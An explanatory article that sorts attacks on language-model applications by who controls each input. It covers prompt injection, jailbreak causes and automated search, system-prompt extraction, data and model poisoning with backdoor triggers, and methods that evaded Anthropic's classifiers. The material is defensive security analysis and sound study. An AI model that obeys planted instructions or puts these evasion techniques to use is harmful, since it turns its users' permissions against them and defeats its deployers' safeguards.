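# Attacks on language-model applications, classified by who controls the input

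## How text and components reach a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Companies build applications around these models, such as chatbots, coding tools, and assistants that sort and answer email. Users type prompts into these applications, outsiders write the emails and web pages the applications read, other people wrote the text the model learned from, and suppliers provide the model and much of the software around it. Any of these parties can put something hostile into an application, and security specialists classify attacks partly by which party did so.

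*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed classification for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The non-profit software security foundation OWASP and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) use many of the same distinctions in their guidance. The classification's practical purpose is to give a company that knows who can write to an input some idea of how to protect it. How well this works depends on how the material reaches the model.

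### One sequence of tokens

A company's staff might use a mail assistant that can read incoming mail, search the company's shared documents and the web, store each employee's preferences, check the calendar and send mail. An employee asks it to answer a client's question about a delivery date. Before the model generates any text, the application has to collect everything the model will need and join it into one text, called the context.

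The context usually opens with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer writes in ordinary language, such as to keep replies brief and never promise a refund. The employee's request, called the user message, comes next, along with any earlier exchange in the same conversation. The application may then add documents. In retrieval, it searches a collection for passages relevant to the request and copies them into the context. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a user asks a financial assistant for a company's net income in one quarter, gets an answer, and then asks about its operating cash flow. The application fetches two documents on that quarter's results and adds them to the context alongside the conversation, so that the model can use them to answer the second question.

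A tool is a function that the application runs at the model's request, such as searching the web or sending an email. The model produces text that names the tool and fills in the details, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. An agent is a program that repeats this loop until the task is complete. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies, warns that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model along with its data. Memory is text that the application saves in one session and inserts into later contexts, such as a note that an employee likes short replies.

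All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, each of them a word or a piece of one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes open models, describes the process in its *Chat templates* documentation. The application holds the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. A template turns the list into one string, with control tokens that mark where each message begins and its role. The last control token opens the assistant's turn. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end. If the application leaves out the marker for the assistant's turn, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. When the employee sends a second message, the application joins up the whole conversation again and passes it to the model as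 a new sequence, as Hugging Face's course on agents explains.

Roles set the priority of text as well as structuring the input. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the system prompt is meant to take priority over the user message, and the model is meant to treat tool output as information rather than instructions.

### Training and suppliers

Before a company can use a model, a developer has to train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine which token it predicts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any team could read and check. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but hasn't been trained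 specifically to answer questions. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller and better set of examples, typically requests paired with ideal answers. In preference training, which comes next, people compare answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they would favour, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

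Few companies build and run every part of a language-model application themselves. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* distinguishes three arrangements. If a company uses a hosted model, the supplier runs the model and the company remains responsible for its own prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and monitoring. If it runs a model obtained elsewhere, it must also check that the files are intact and keep the servers secure. If it trains or adapts a model, it is also responsible for the training data and the resulting model. Many products mix these arrangements, so OWASP advises companies to record who is responsible for each component. Software packages and connectors, the programs that link an application to an outside service, also usually come from suppliers.

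The mail assistant is a mixture of this kind. It runs on an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, and the company has fine-tuned that model on its own past correspondence. The software around it relies on third-party packages, and another firm supplies the calendar connector. That gives the assistant a long list of inputs:

| Input | When it enters | Who can write to it |
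|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Every response | The company's developers |
| User message | Every response | The employee using the assistant |
| Incoming mail | When the assistant reads the mailbox | Anyone who has the address |
| Shared documents | When a search returns them | Staff, and any client or contractor with editing rights |
| Web pages | When a search returns them | Anyone who can publish or edit a page |
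| Calendar entries | When the assistant calls the connector | Staff, anyone who can send an invitation, and the connector's supplier |
| Stored preferences | Later sessions | The employee, and indirectly anyone whose text was in the context when the assistant saved a note |
| Past correspondence | Fine-tuning | Staff, and everyone who wrote to them |
| Pre-training and preference data | Before the company obtains the model | Authors of public web pages, and people who write or compare answers for the developer |
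| Model parameters | Installation | The model's developer, and anyone who alters a copy on its way to the company |
| Packages and connector code | Installation and every update | Their maintainers and suppliers |

A stranger who emails the company can get text to the model in at least two ways. The assistant may read the message the same afternoon, and the company may include it in the correspondence it next uses to fine-tune the model.

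### Data and instructions

Language models cannot reliably keep their owner's instructions apart from text that they only have to process, which makes it more important who can write to an input. Databases can keep commands apart from other text. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language in which programs send commands to a database, into a field on a web page. A carelessly written application pastes the fragment into a command, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the application sends the command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as values for the gaps. The structure of the command is fixed before the gaps are filled, so nothing that a visitor types can change it.

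Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar flaw in language models. Data and instructions do not reach the model in separate channels, so an attacker can send instructions through a channel the developer intended for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, agrees that the flaws are similar but thinks the resemblance misleads people. David C gives the example of a model asked to score job applicants' CVs. If an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may treat that line as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query to prevent this. A database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can filter out suspicious text, train the model to favour real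 instructions, or mark which passages are data, but in David C's view each of these methods imposes a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none.

The essay instead proposes a comparison with the confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a system directory and had permission to write to files there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

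Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to state which one a request relied on. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the program holding them to write to it. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics and one from the user for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, and so could not direct the debugging output there.

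MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the problem more generally as a program forwarding a request without preserving its original source, so that the request appears to be the program's own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same pattern in agents, using the example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out every step.

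Hardy's compiler could be fixed by giving it a way to keep the two authorities apart. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no such way. The mail assistant acts with an employee's authority to read documents and send mail, but the employee's request and a stranger's email are in the same sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably tie a command to the person who gave it. The essay therefore advises designers to reduce the likelihood and the damage of an attack, chiefly by limiting what the system may do, and to look for another technology where the remaining risk is too high. David C also warns that the history of SQL injection may repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

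However, the term "confused deputy" settles little because, as MITRE notes, it could apply to most vulnerabilities that involve an active attacker, including SQL injection. David C's case rests on the word "inherently", a claim that experiments can partly test. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) does so with a dataset of 9,160 pairs, each an instruction and some data to apply it to. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction, once among the instructions and once in the data, and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. None of the models tested achieved high separation, and careful prompting and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful. Other researchers want to change the design itself, and *ASIDE*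 (2025) applies the same test to models whose architecture separates instructions from data. The missing boundary may therefore be a feature of current designs more than of language models as such.

Newer models ignore many planted commands. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page that an agent had to summarise, all but one of the models they tested obeyed in at most 2 percent of attempts. They doubt that the models resisted by identifying where the text came from. To test this, they trained a classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The classifier was trained on identical web text inside different role markers, so it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning, and found that the style of the text affected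 the assigned role more than the markers did. The classifier gave an average probability that this passage was the model's reasoning of 85 percent with the correct markers, 83 percent with no markers, and 85 percent when markers labelled all of it as the user's.

That detailed case study used one fairly small open model, though Ye and colleagues report the same tendency in others. Training teaches models to favour some sources over others, so David C's claim that they make no distinction is too strong if taken literally. But training does not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works.

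### What attackers want

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into four groups:

- Availability: the attacker disrupts other people's use of the system, for example with an email that sends the mail assistant into an endless round of searches.
- Integrity: the attacker makes the system produce output that serves the attacker, such as an invoice summary with the wrong account number.
- Privacy: the attacker obtains restricted information that the system contains or can reach, from training data to the contents of a mailbox.
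- Misuse: the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce, for instance to have it write fraudulent mail.

An attacker's goal does not identify the attacker. Someone who wants the contents of a mailbox might be an employee, a stranger sending mail or the maintainer of a software package. One technique can also serve several goals, so Vassilev and colleagues list instructions planted in outside content under availability, integrity and privacy. They also classify attacks by what the attacker controls, which can be prompts, outside resources, training data or the model itself.

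## Classifying attacks by who controls the input

To classify an attack, an analyst finds the hostile material, identifies who wrote it, and determines what position let the writer get it into the system. That position determines the class, regardless of the writer's identity, the attack's purpose, or whom it harms. A thief who logs in with an employee's stolen password counts as a user because the thief can type whatever the employee could. An employee who types prompts and also edits a shared document that the assistant reads holds two positions, and the class depends on which one the employee used for the attack.

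When classifying an attack, who wrote the input matters more than how it reached the model. Suppose an employee copies a paragraph from a web page into the chat, and the page's author has hidden an instruction in it. The instruction arrives as part of the user message, but the employee isn't attacking anyone. Vassilev and colleagues define a direct prompting attack as one in which the attacker is the system's primary user. They describe indirect prompt injection as the work of a third party, often with the primary user as the victim. By those definitions, the copied paragraph is an indirect injection, and its author is a content planter.

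The developers who write the system prompt have no class of their own, because the classification takes the viewpoint of the company that owns the application and treats its developers as trusted.

### Four capabilities and four parties

The scheme in Vassilev and colleagues uses five criteria: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and the attacker's knowledge. Capabilities come closest to the question of who controls the input. For generative AI there are four:

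- Query access: the attacker can submit crafted queries to a model or to an application built on it. This is the position of a user.
- Resource control: the attacker can modify documents, web pages or other material that the model will take in at run time. Content planters have this capability.
- Training data control: the attacker can insert or modify some of the examples from which the model learns, as training-data writers can.
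- Model control: the attacker can modify the model's parameters. Suppliers can do this, and so can anyone who alters a copy before the company installs it.

Each capability comes in degrees. Some services let a user adjust how randomly the model picks its tokens, or return each token's probability along with the text, which gives an attacker more control or information. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. One who has the parameters can calculate which changes to a prompt will have the most effect, while one who sees only the replies has to find them by trial and error. Open-weight models narrow this gap because some attacks developed on them also work on closed models.

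This scheme dates from March 2025 and is still NIST's latest, according to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues. NIST posted a corrected file in April 2025. In June, it noted an error in the index of attacks that it intends to fix in a future revision.

### Where capabilities and parties diverge

A capability is something an attacker can do, and one attacker may have several. For example, anyone who can open an account with a public chatbot has query access, including a person who mainly attacks through web pages. The mismatch between capabilities and kinds of attacker is more serious for training data, models and code.

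Vassilev and colleagues discuss data poisoning alongside model poisoning in their chapter on supply chain attacks, because AI developers rely on outsiders to collect and rate data as well as to write software. Their index, however, lists data poisoning under the goals it can serve and only model poisoning under supply chain attacks. The supply chain label fits when a company installs a ready-made model, because the effects of any poisoned pre-training data arrive in the supplier's parameters. It doesn't fit the mail assistant's fine-tuning data, which comes from the company's own mailbox, not from a supplier. Even for a ready-made model, there is reason to distinguish the supplier from the attacker, because an honest supplier can sell a model that a stranger has poisoned.

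Model control has the opposite problem, because it includes people who don't supply a model to anyone. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples, which gives the customer a private version with different parameters. Vassilev and colleagues count this as model control and describe fine-tuning circumvention, in which an attacker uses it to remove the model's refusals or other safety measures. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. The customer is attacking the supplier's restrictions, whereas in model poisoning a supplier attacks customers. Classified by input, this customer is a training-data writer, though their purpose resembles that of a user attempting a jailbreak. The customer becomes a supplier only by passing the altered model on to someone else.

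None of the four capabilities covers ordinary code. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI inherits many weaknesses of the traditional software supply chain, but they limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. For example, if the firm that supplies the mail assistant's calendar connector plants instructions in the calendar entries it returns, the firm is using resource control. But if the connector's own code copies the employee's files to another server, the firm needs none of the four capabilities, so the attack falls outside the taxonomy. Classifying by party assigns both attacks to the supplier, which is more useful to a company deciding whether to install the connector.

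### The inputs as a formula

Some notation makes it easier to see what each party can reach. For a single response, the model computes

y = M_θ(s, u, r)

where y is the text that the model produces, s is the system prompt, u is the user's text, and r is everything that the application retrieves, including web pages, tool results and stored memory. The subscript θ stands for the model's parameters, which come from training:

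θ = Train(D, θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the model the company obtained from its supplier, and D is the data the company used to train it further. If the company does no further training, θ is θ₀. The code around both lines, c, collects s, u and r, runs the model, and carries out any tool call in y.

Developers write s, and users write u. Content planters can write part of r, and training-data writers can write part of D. Suppliers provide θ₀ and much of c.

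The model receives s, u and r as a single sequence of tokens, so the commas in M_θ(s, u, r) do not represent enforced boundaries. A content planter can write only in r, but can phrase that text to look as if it came from s or u.

The developer produced the supplied model with the same kind of operation, θ₀ = Train(D₀, θ_start), where D₀ is the pre-training data and θ_start is a set of random numbers. For the developer, someone who wrote a page in D₀ is a training-data writer. The company receives that person's influence as part of θ₀ and can't inspect it separately. In this sense, data poisoning is a supply chain problem.

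Outputs can also become inputs. Tool results and saved notes return to the model as part of r. If the company fine-tunes on old conversations, the u from those conversations becomes part of a later D.

### What each party can and cannot do

A user can change u immediately and sees y within seconds, so a failed attempt costs little and gives the user a hint for the next one. Because models usually choose tokens partly at random, even an identical prompt may fail once and succeed later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

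1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2 percent, a hundred attempts have about an 87 percent chance of at least one success. This calculation simplifies by treating the attempts as independent. In practice, repeating a phrase that a filter always blocks achieves nothing, and an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise p. Still, a low success rate per attempt is weak protection against someone who loses nothing by trying again.

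The user's reach is narrower because the text in u affects only one conversation, unless the application stores something from it. Whether the user can harm anyone else depends on what c does with y, such as sending an email or changing a shared record.

A content planter's text does nothing until someone's request, or an agent's own search, brings it into a context, and the planter usually can't choose when that happens or what else the context will contain. The planter also doesn't see y, so to find out whether an attack worked, they have to make the attack itself report back. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that make the system send private data to a web address the attacker controls, which would also tell the attacker that the injection had worked. A planter who can get an account on the same product has an easier option, which is to test attacks as a user, with all the feedback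 a user gets, and plant only the version that succeeded.

An attacker who plants a document has to wait for someone's request to retrieve it, but one document in a shared collection can affect everyone whose requests do. Each time, the system acts with that person's permissions. The attack can continue until someone removes the document, or longer if the assistant has already saved a note based on it.

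Training-data writers have to act before Train runs, perhaps months before anyone uses the model. Their influence is indirect because training combines their examples with all the others in D. But any influence they do have on θ is present in every response to every user, since every response uses θ. Deleting the hostile examples afterwards changes D but not θ, so the company has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version. These writers also get little feedback. Each training run is roughly one attempt, and they learn the outcome only after release, and only if they can query the model.

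A backdoor also requires its trigger to appear in the context at run time. An attacker with query access can type the trigger; otherwise, they must plant it in r or choose a phrase that ordinary users will write on their own. Vassilev and colleagues mention both designs: a word that works as a jailbreak whenever someone submits it, and a phrase that makes the model summarise badly whenever a query happens to contain it. In the formula, the attack needs D and either u or r, so it can involve two parties or one party in two positions.

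Suppliers of parameters can set θ₀ directly instead of relying on training to pick up their examples. They can also test the altered model on any number of inputs before releasing it, which gives them better feedback than any other party. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning and additional safety training, so the customer's own fine-tuning may not remove hidden behaviour. The altered model affects every customer who installs it, for as long as they use it.

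Parameters determine only y, however. If c includes no tool for sending mail, a model with a poisoned θ₀ can't send any, although it can still give an employee a false answer. Suppliers of code don't have this limit, because their code handles s, u, r and y. A malicious package can copy all of them, replace an answer, or call a tool that the model never requested. It can also send the results back to the supplier, who can then change the package in the next update. Training M_θ to resist manipulation doesn't protect against this, because the package doesn't need to manipulate the model.

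### Other ways to sort the same attacks

Other schemes sort these attacks by goal, by life-cycle stage, by ranked risk or by tactic.

Vassilev and colleagues organise their diagram of attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. Each goal has its own circle, with the capabilities that serve it around the edge and the attacks attached to those capabilities. This helps a company that starts from what it most wants to protect, such as client records. It is less useful for deciding where to put a control, because every party appears under several goals.

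OWASP's AI Exchange, an online handbook that includes the *AI Security Overview*, sorts threats by life-cycle stage. It separates input threats, which reach the model through its use, from development-time threats, such as data poisoning, and conventional security threats to the running system, such as leaks of input. These divisions suit an organisation in which different teams build and operate the system. But they group users with attackers who plant content, even though a user can retry at once and a planter may never learn what happened.

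A different OWASP project ranks risks by importance. OWASP (2026) calls its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* the project's flagship guidance on the most critical security risks. The entries, in the order that SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives, are:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, meaning more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs
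4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, meaning use of the model heavy enough to disrupt the service or run up large costs
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, meaning disclosure of system prompts, tool descriptions and other text not intended for users
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, meaning flaws in the numerical indexes that retrieval searches
10. Improper output handling, meaning that other software acts on the model's output without checking it

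Of the entries in the OWASP Top 10, only prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning describe ways for hostile material to enter an application. Excessive agency and improper output handling are faults in the application's design, which any party might exploit. Sensitive information disclosure and misinformation are outcomes that can occur without an attacker, as when an employee accidentally types a client's details into a model or a model confidently gives a wrong answer. The prompt injection entry covers both users and people who plant content, since CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains it as untrusted input that alters the model's instructions "directly or through content it retrieves". Some of this reflects the list's purpose, as OWASP's AI Exchange recommends the Top 10 for quick awareness and warns that it is intentionally incomplete.

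MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, organizes them by tactic, the attacker's immediate purpose at one step of an intrusion, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. A stranger's email to the mail assistant might enter through the mailbox, survive as a saved note, and then cause the assistant to forward documents. A malicious calendar connector could go through the same steps. Tactics help a security team decide what to watch for at each step, but they do little to identify who started the attack, so the table below has no column for ATLAS.

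| Party | Capability (NIST) | Goals (NIST) | Stage (AI Exchange) | Closest entries in the 2026 Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Query access | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse | Input | Prompt injection; hidden context exposure; unbounded consumption |
| Content planter | Resource control | Availability, integrity, privacy | Input | Prompt injection; vector and embedding weaknesses |
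| Training-data writer | Training data control | Availability, integrity, privacy; also misuse, where a backdoor works as a jailbreak | Development time | Data and model poisoning; supply chain, if the data comes from outside |
| Supplier | Model control for parameters; none for code | Model poisoning has its own supply chain heading in the index | Development time for a supplied model; conventional runtime security for code in a running system | Supply chain; data and model poisoning |

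These placements are inferences from the definitions in each scheme. An appendix to the 2026 Top 10 maps its entries to nine other frameworks, which Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists. They include ATLAS and two NIST documents (the AI Risk Management Framework and a companion on generative AI), but not NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy, which contains the four capabilities.

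OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (September 2026) is broader. It connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, NIST and ISO standards, and the EU AI Act. It is organized by vulnerability rather than by party, so a company worried about a particular outsider would first have to decide which vulnerabilities that outsider could exploit, then use the crosswalk to find controls.

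### How OWASP ranked the risks

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, and researchers described the indirect form in 2023. OWASP published its first Top 10 for LLM applications the same year, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, which counts the 2026 edition as the third, after the one for 2025. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical at first and that prompt injection seemed as avoidable as SQL injection. He now considers that assumption false and prompt injection inevitable.

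The 2023 and 2025 editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, as ReversingLabs reports, the project checked that judgement against incidents. It gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these records, 6,639, or 86 percent, contained enough detail to sort. In the final ranking, practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters and incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders gave votes the larger share because a single noisy year of data could otherwise override the combined judgement of hundreds of specialists. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry where votes and incidents differed widely.

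Practitioners voted prompt injection first, as they had in the earlier editions, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If OWASP is right, the low count reflects companies' spending on defence and understates the danger to a company that spends less.

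The weights alone don't explain why prompt injection came first overall. It ranked first in the vote but eleventh or lower on incidents, so the weighted average of its ranks would be at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure came second overall, and Invicti reports that votes and incidents fully agreed about it. If it ranked second on both, its lower average of 2 would have put it first. The project presumably combined scores rather than ranks, with prompt injection leading the vote by enough to outweigh its low rank on incidents.

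OWASP's explanation is plausible, but incident counts can't confirm it, because a small risk would also produce few incidents. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them, which would be odd if counts were low because models had become hard to fool. His claim and OWASP's explanation can both be true if the successful defences are mostly outside the model, in limits on what it can reach. Some injections may also be recorded under other names. An email that tricks an assistant into leaking a mailbox could count as an injection or as a disclosure, depending on whether the record describes the cause or the result. Vulnerability databases also mainly record flaws in particular products, so the general tendency of language models to follow planted text is hard to record in them.

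The incident data changed the ranking more for risks that don't require an attacker. Practitioners had ranked misinformation near the bottom, but the incident data put it near the top, which was the widest gap on the list according to Invicti. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh as a result. A wrong answer matters more when an agent acts on it, for instance by filing an urgent report about a software flaw that doesn't exist. The incident figures combine attacks with ordinary mistakes, so a company should be careful when using them to decide which outsiders to worry about.

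Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, supported by both votes and incidents, and moved the entries for supply chain and for data and model poisoning down one place each. Companies had given models more tools and permissions since the previous edition. In the formula, this changes c, so the same y can now send mail, modify files or spend money. A hostile prompt, a planted document and a poisoned model all become more dangerous, even if none of the three parties has gained a new means of access.

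## Users who attack through their own prompts

Direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the person typing the prompts, include several quite different offences. They break different people's rules and harm different people, as the mail assistant shows:

| Kind of attack | Example | Whose rule the user breaks | Main victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user gets the assistant to write a convincing fraudulent email | The model developer's | Outsiders who receive the email |
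| Direct prompt injection | The user gets it to promise a refund, which the system prompt forbids | The company's | The company |
| Extraction | The user gets it to repeat confidential text from its context or training data | The company's or the model supplier's | The company, the supplier, and people whom the text describes |
| Tool abuse | The user gets it to search a colleague's mailbox | The company's | Colleagues or, in a public product, other customers |

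A prompt can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection, such as one that produces a fraudulent email when the model developer and the system prompt both forbid it. People also use the terms loosely, and the index in Vassilev and colleagues lists the whole class as "prompt injection". The distinction is still useful for assigning work, because a model developer can train against requests that it forbids everywhere, but only the company that deploys the model knows that company's own rules, such as its refund policy.

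Jailbreaks are unusual because the user gets the text they wanted, and the harm falls later on someone outside the conversation who may never learn that a model wrote it. The supplier therefore can't rely on its customers to report the problem.

### What users can extract

Users can most easily extract text that the application has just put into the context. Companies often regard their system prompts as trade secrets, but Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60 percent of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. The same requests work on retrieved documents. If an application fetches database rows for the model to summarise, a user can ask for the rows themselves. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP widened its category to include such material in 2026, when it renamed "system prompt leakage" as "hidden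 context exposure".

One defence compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks replies that repeat long stretches of it. A user can evade this check by asking for a translation or a paraphrase. Vassilev and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously proven that defences of this kind work. It is safer to assume that users can read the system prompt and to keep passwords and client data out of it.

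Training data is harder to extract. Researchers showed some years ago that a model given the opening words of a memorised passage may continue with the rest, including email addresses and phone numbers. Prior knowledge helps attackers recover more, and larger models are more likely to repeat text exactly. The results are unreliable, since a model may attach a real phone number to the wrong person. Users have also extracted facts about the model itself. In one case, researchers used carefully chosen queries to work out the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial models.

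### Why jailbreaks work

Vassilev and colleagues give two causes for the jailbreaks that people write by hand, one of which they call competing objectives. Training gives a model several tendencies, such as following the user's instructions, keeping to a requested style or role, and refusing harmful requests. In most conversations these agree. An attacker writes a prompt that makes them conflict, for example by assigning the model a role in which refusing would be out of character, or by ruling out the wording that refusals normally use. Text generation helps the attacker because each token depends on those before it, so a refusal becomes less likely once a reply has opened with agreement.

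The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers far less text than pre-training, so the model can answer some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. For example, it may understand a request in a rare language or a simple cipher well enough to answer it, even though its safety training contained nothing similar.

Developers can narrow the mismatch by adding more languages and formats to the safety training, though they can't cover everything in the pre-training data. Competing objectives are harder to remove, because a model that didn't follow its users' instructions would be of little use.

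Automated search can find jailbreaks without a person having to understand why they work. The attacker picks something measurable, such as the probability that a reply will open with agreement, and a program repeatedly changes the prompt to increase it. An attacker who can only query the model, without access to its parameters, can still automate the search with a loop of three models in which one writes prompts, the target answers them, and a third scores the answers. This loop can run unattended.

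A jailbreak found by search is more useful to an attacker if it is universal or transferable. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, so an attacker can find it once and reuse it. A transferable jailbreak works on models other than the one it was found on, so an attacker can search privately on an open-weight model and send only the finished prompt to a commercial service.

### Training the model to refuse

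In safety training, the developer adds harmful requests to the fine-tuning examples, with refusals as the ideal answers, and rewards refusals in preference training. In adversarial training, the developer also collects prompts that have succeeded as attacks and trains the model to refuse those too. Both methods change the model's parameters, so they add no computation to a reply and take effect in every application that uses the model.

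They are only habits, however, and a user can probe them for as long as the account lasts. Vassilev and colleagues warn that tests may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck than the testers could find. A fair test uses adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Researchers tested twelve published defences this way in 2025.

More capable models do not necessarily refuse more reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models, often with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with the success rate of attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well the models resisted those attacks. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers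 put into them.

Developers can also try to limit the harmful knowledge that a jailbreak could release. Some have tried to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that recovered the supposedly unlearned material. Removing the material before training looks more promising for open-weight models, whose users can easily remove refusals and switch off any separate filter. AISI describes the evidence as early and doesn't yet know how precisely this method can remove dangerous knowledge while keeping useful knowledge.

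### Classifiers on input and output

A classifier here is a separate model that reads the prompt, the reply or both and estimates the probability that the exchange is forbidden. The application blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so the share of attacks a classifier stops means little without the share of harmless requests it blocks.

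The attacker now has to find a prompt that the model answers and the classifier allows. Vassilev and colleagues caution that this may be easier than it sounds, because users can attack classifiers too, and a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

The best-documented classifiers come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a method that starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. The rules might permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Models generate many example conversations from the rules, and the classifiers learn from those. In Anthropic's tests, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers also increased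 computation by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in that design and a replacement for it. The original used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by scattering a request in harmless-looking pieces through a long input, and past the reply classifier by having the model answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. Two of the attacks in the paper also cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent. An attacker may therefore get past the safeguards but receive a poor answer, although the gap between the two figures suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

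The replacement is an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It took 50% more compute to run than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a screening step that needs little compute in front of it. The screen passes suspicious exchanges on for a closer look instead of refusing them, so many false alarms are acceptable.

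In the final version, the screen is a linear probe. As a model processes each token it computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. The probe turns them into a probability:

p_t = σ(w · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, w and b are weights the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Averaging the score over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd word from triggering an alarm. The probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. When its score is high enough, a full classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. Mistakes also overlapped less between the probe and an external classifier than between two external classifiers, which partly addresses the worry about shared failures.

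In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of exchanges for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to look for a strategy that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic classed a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

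| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 |
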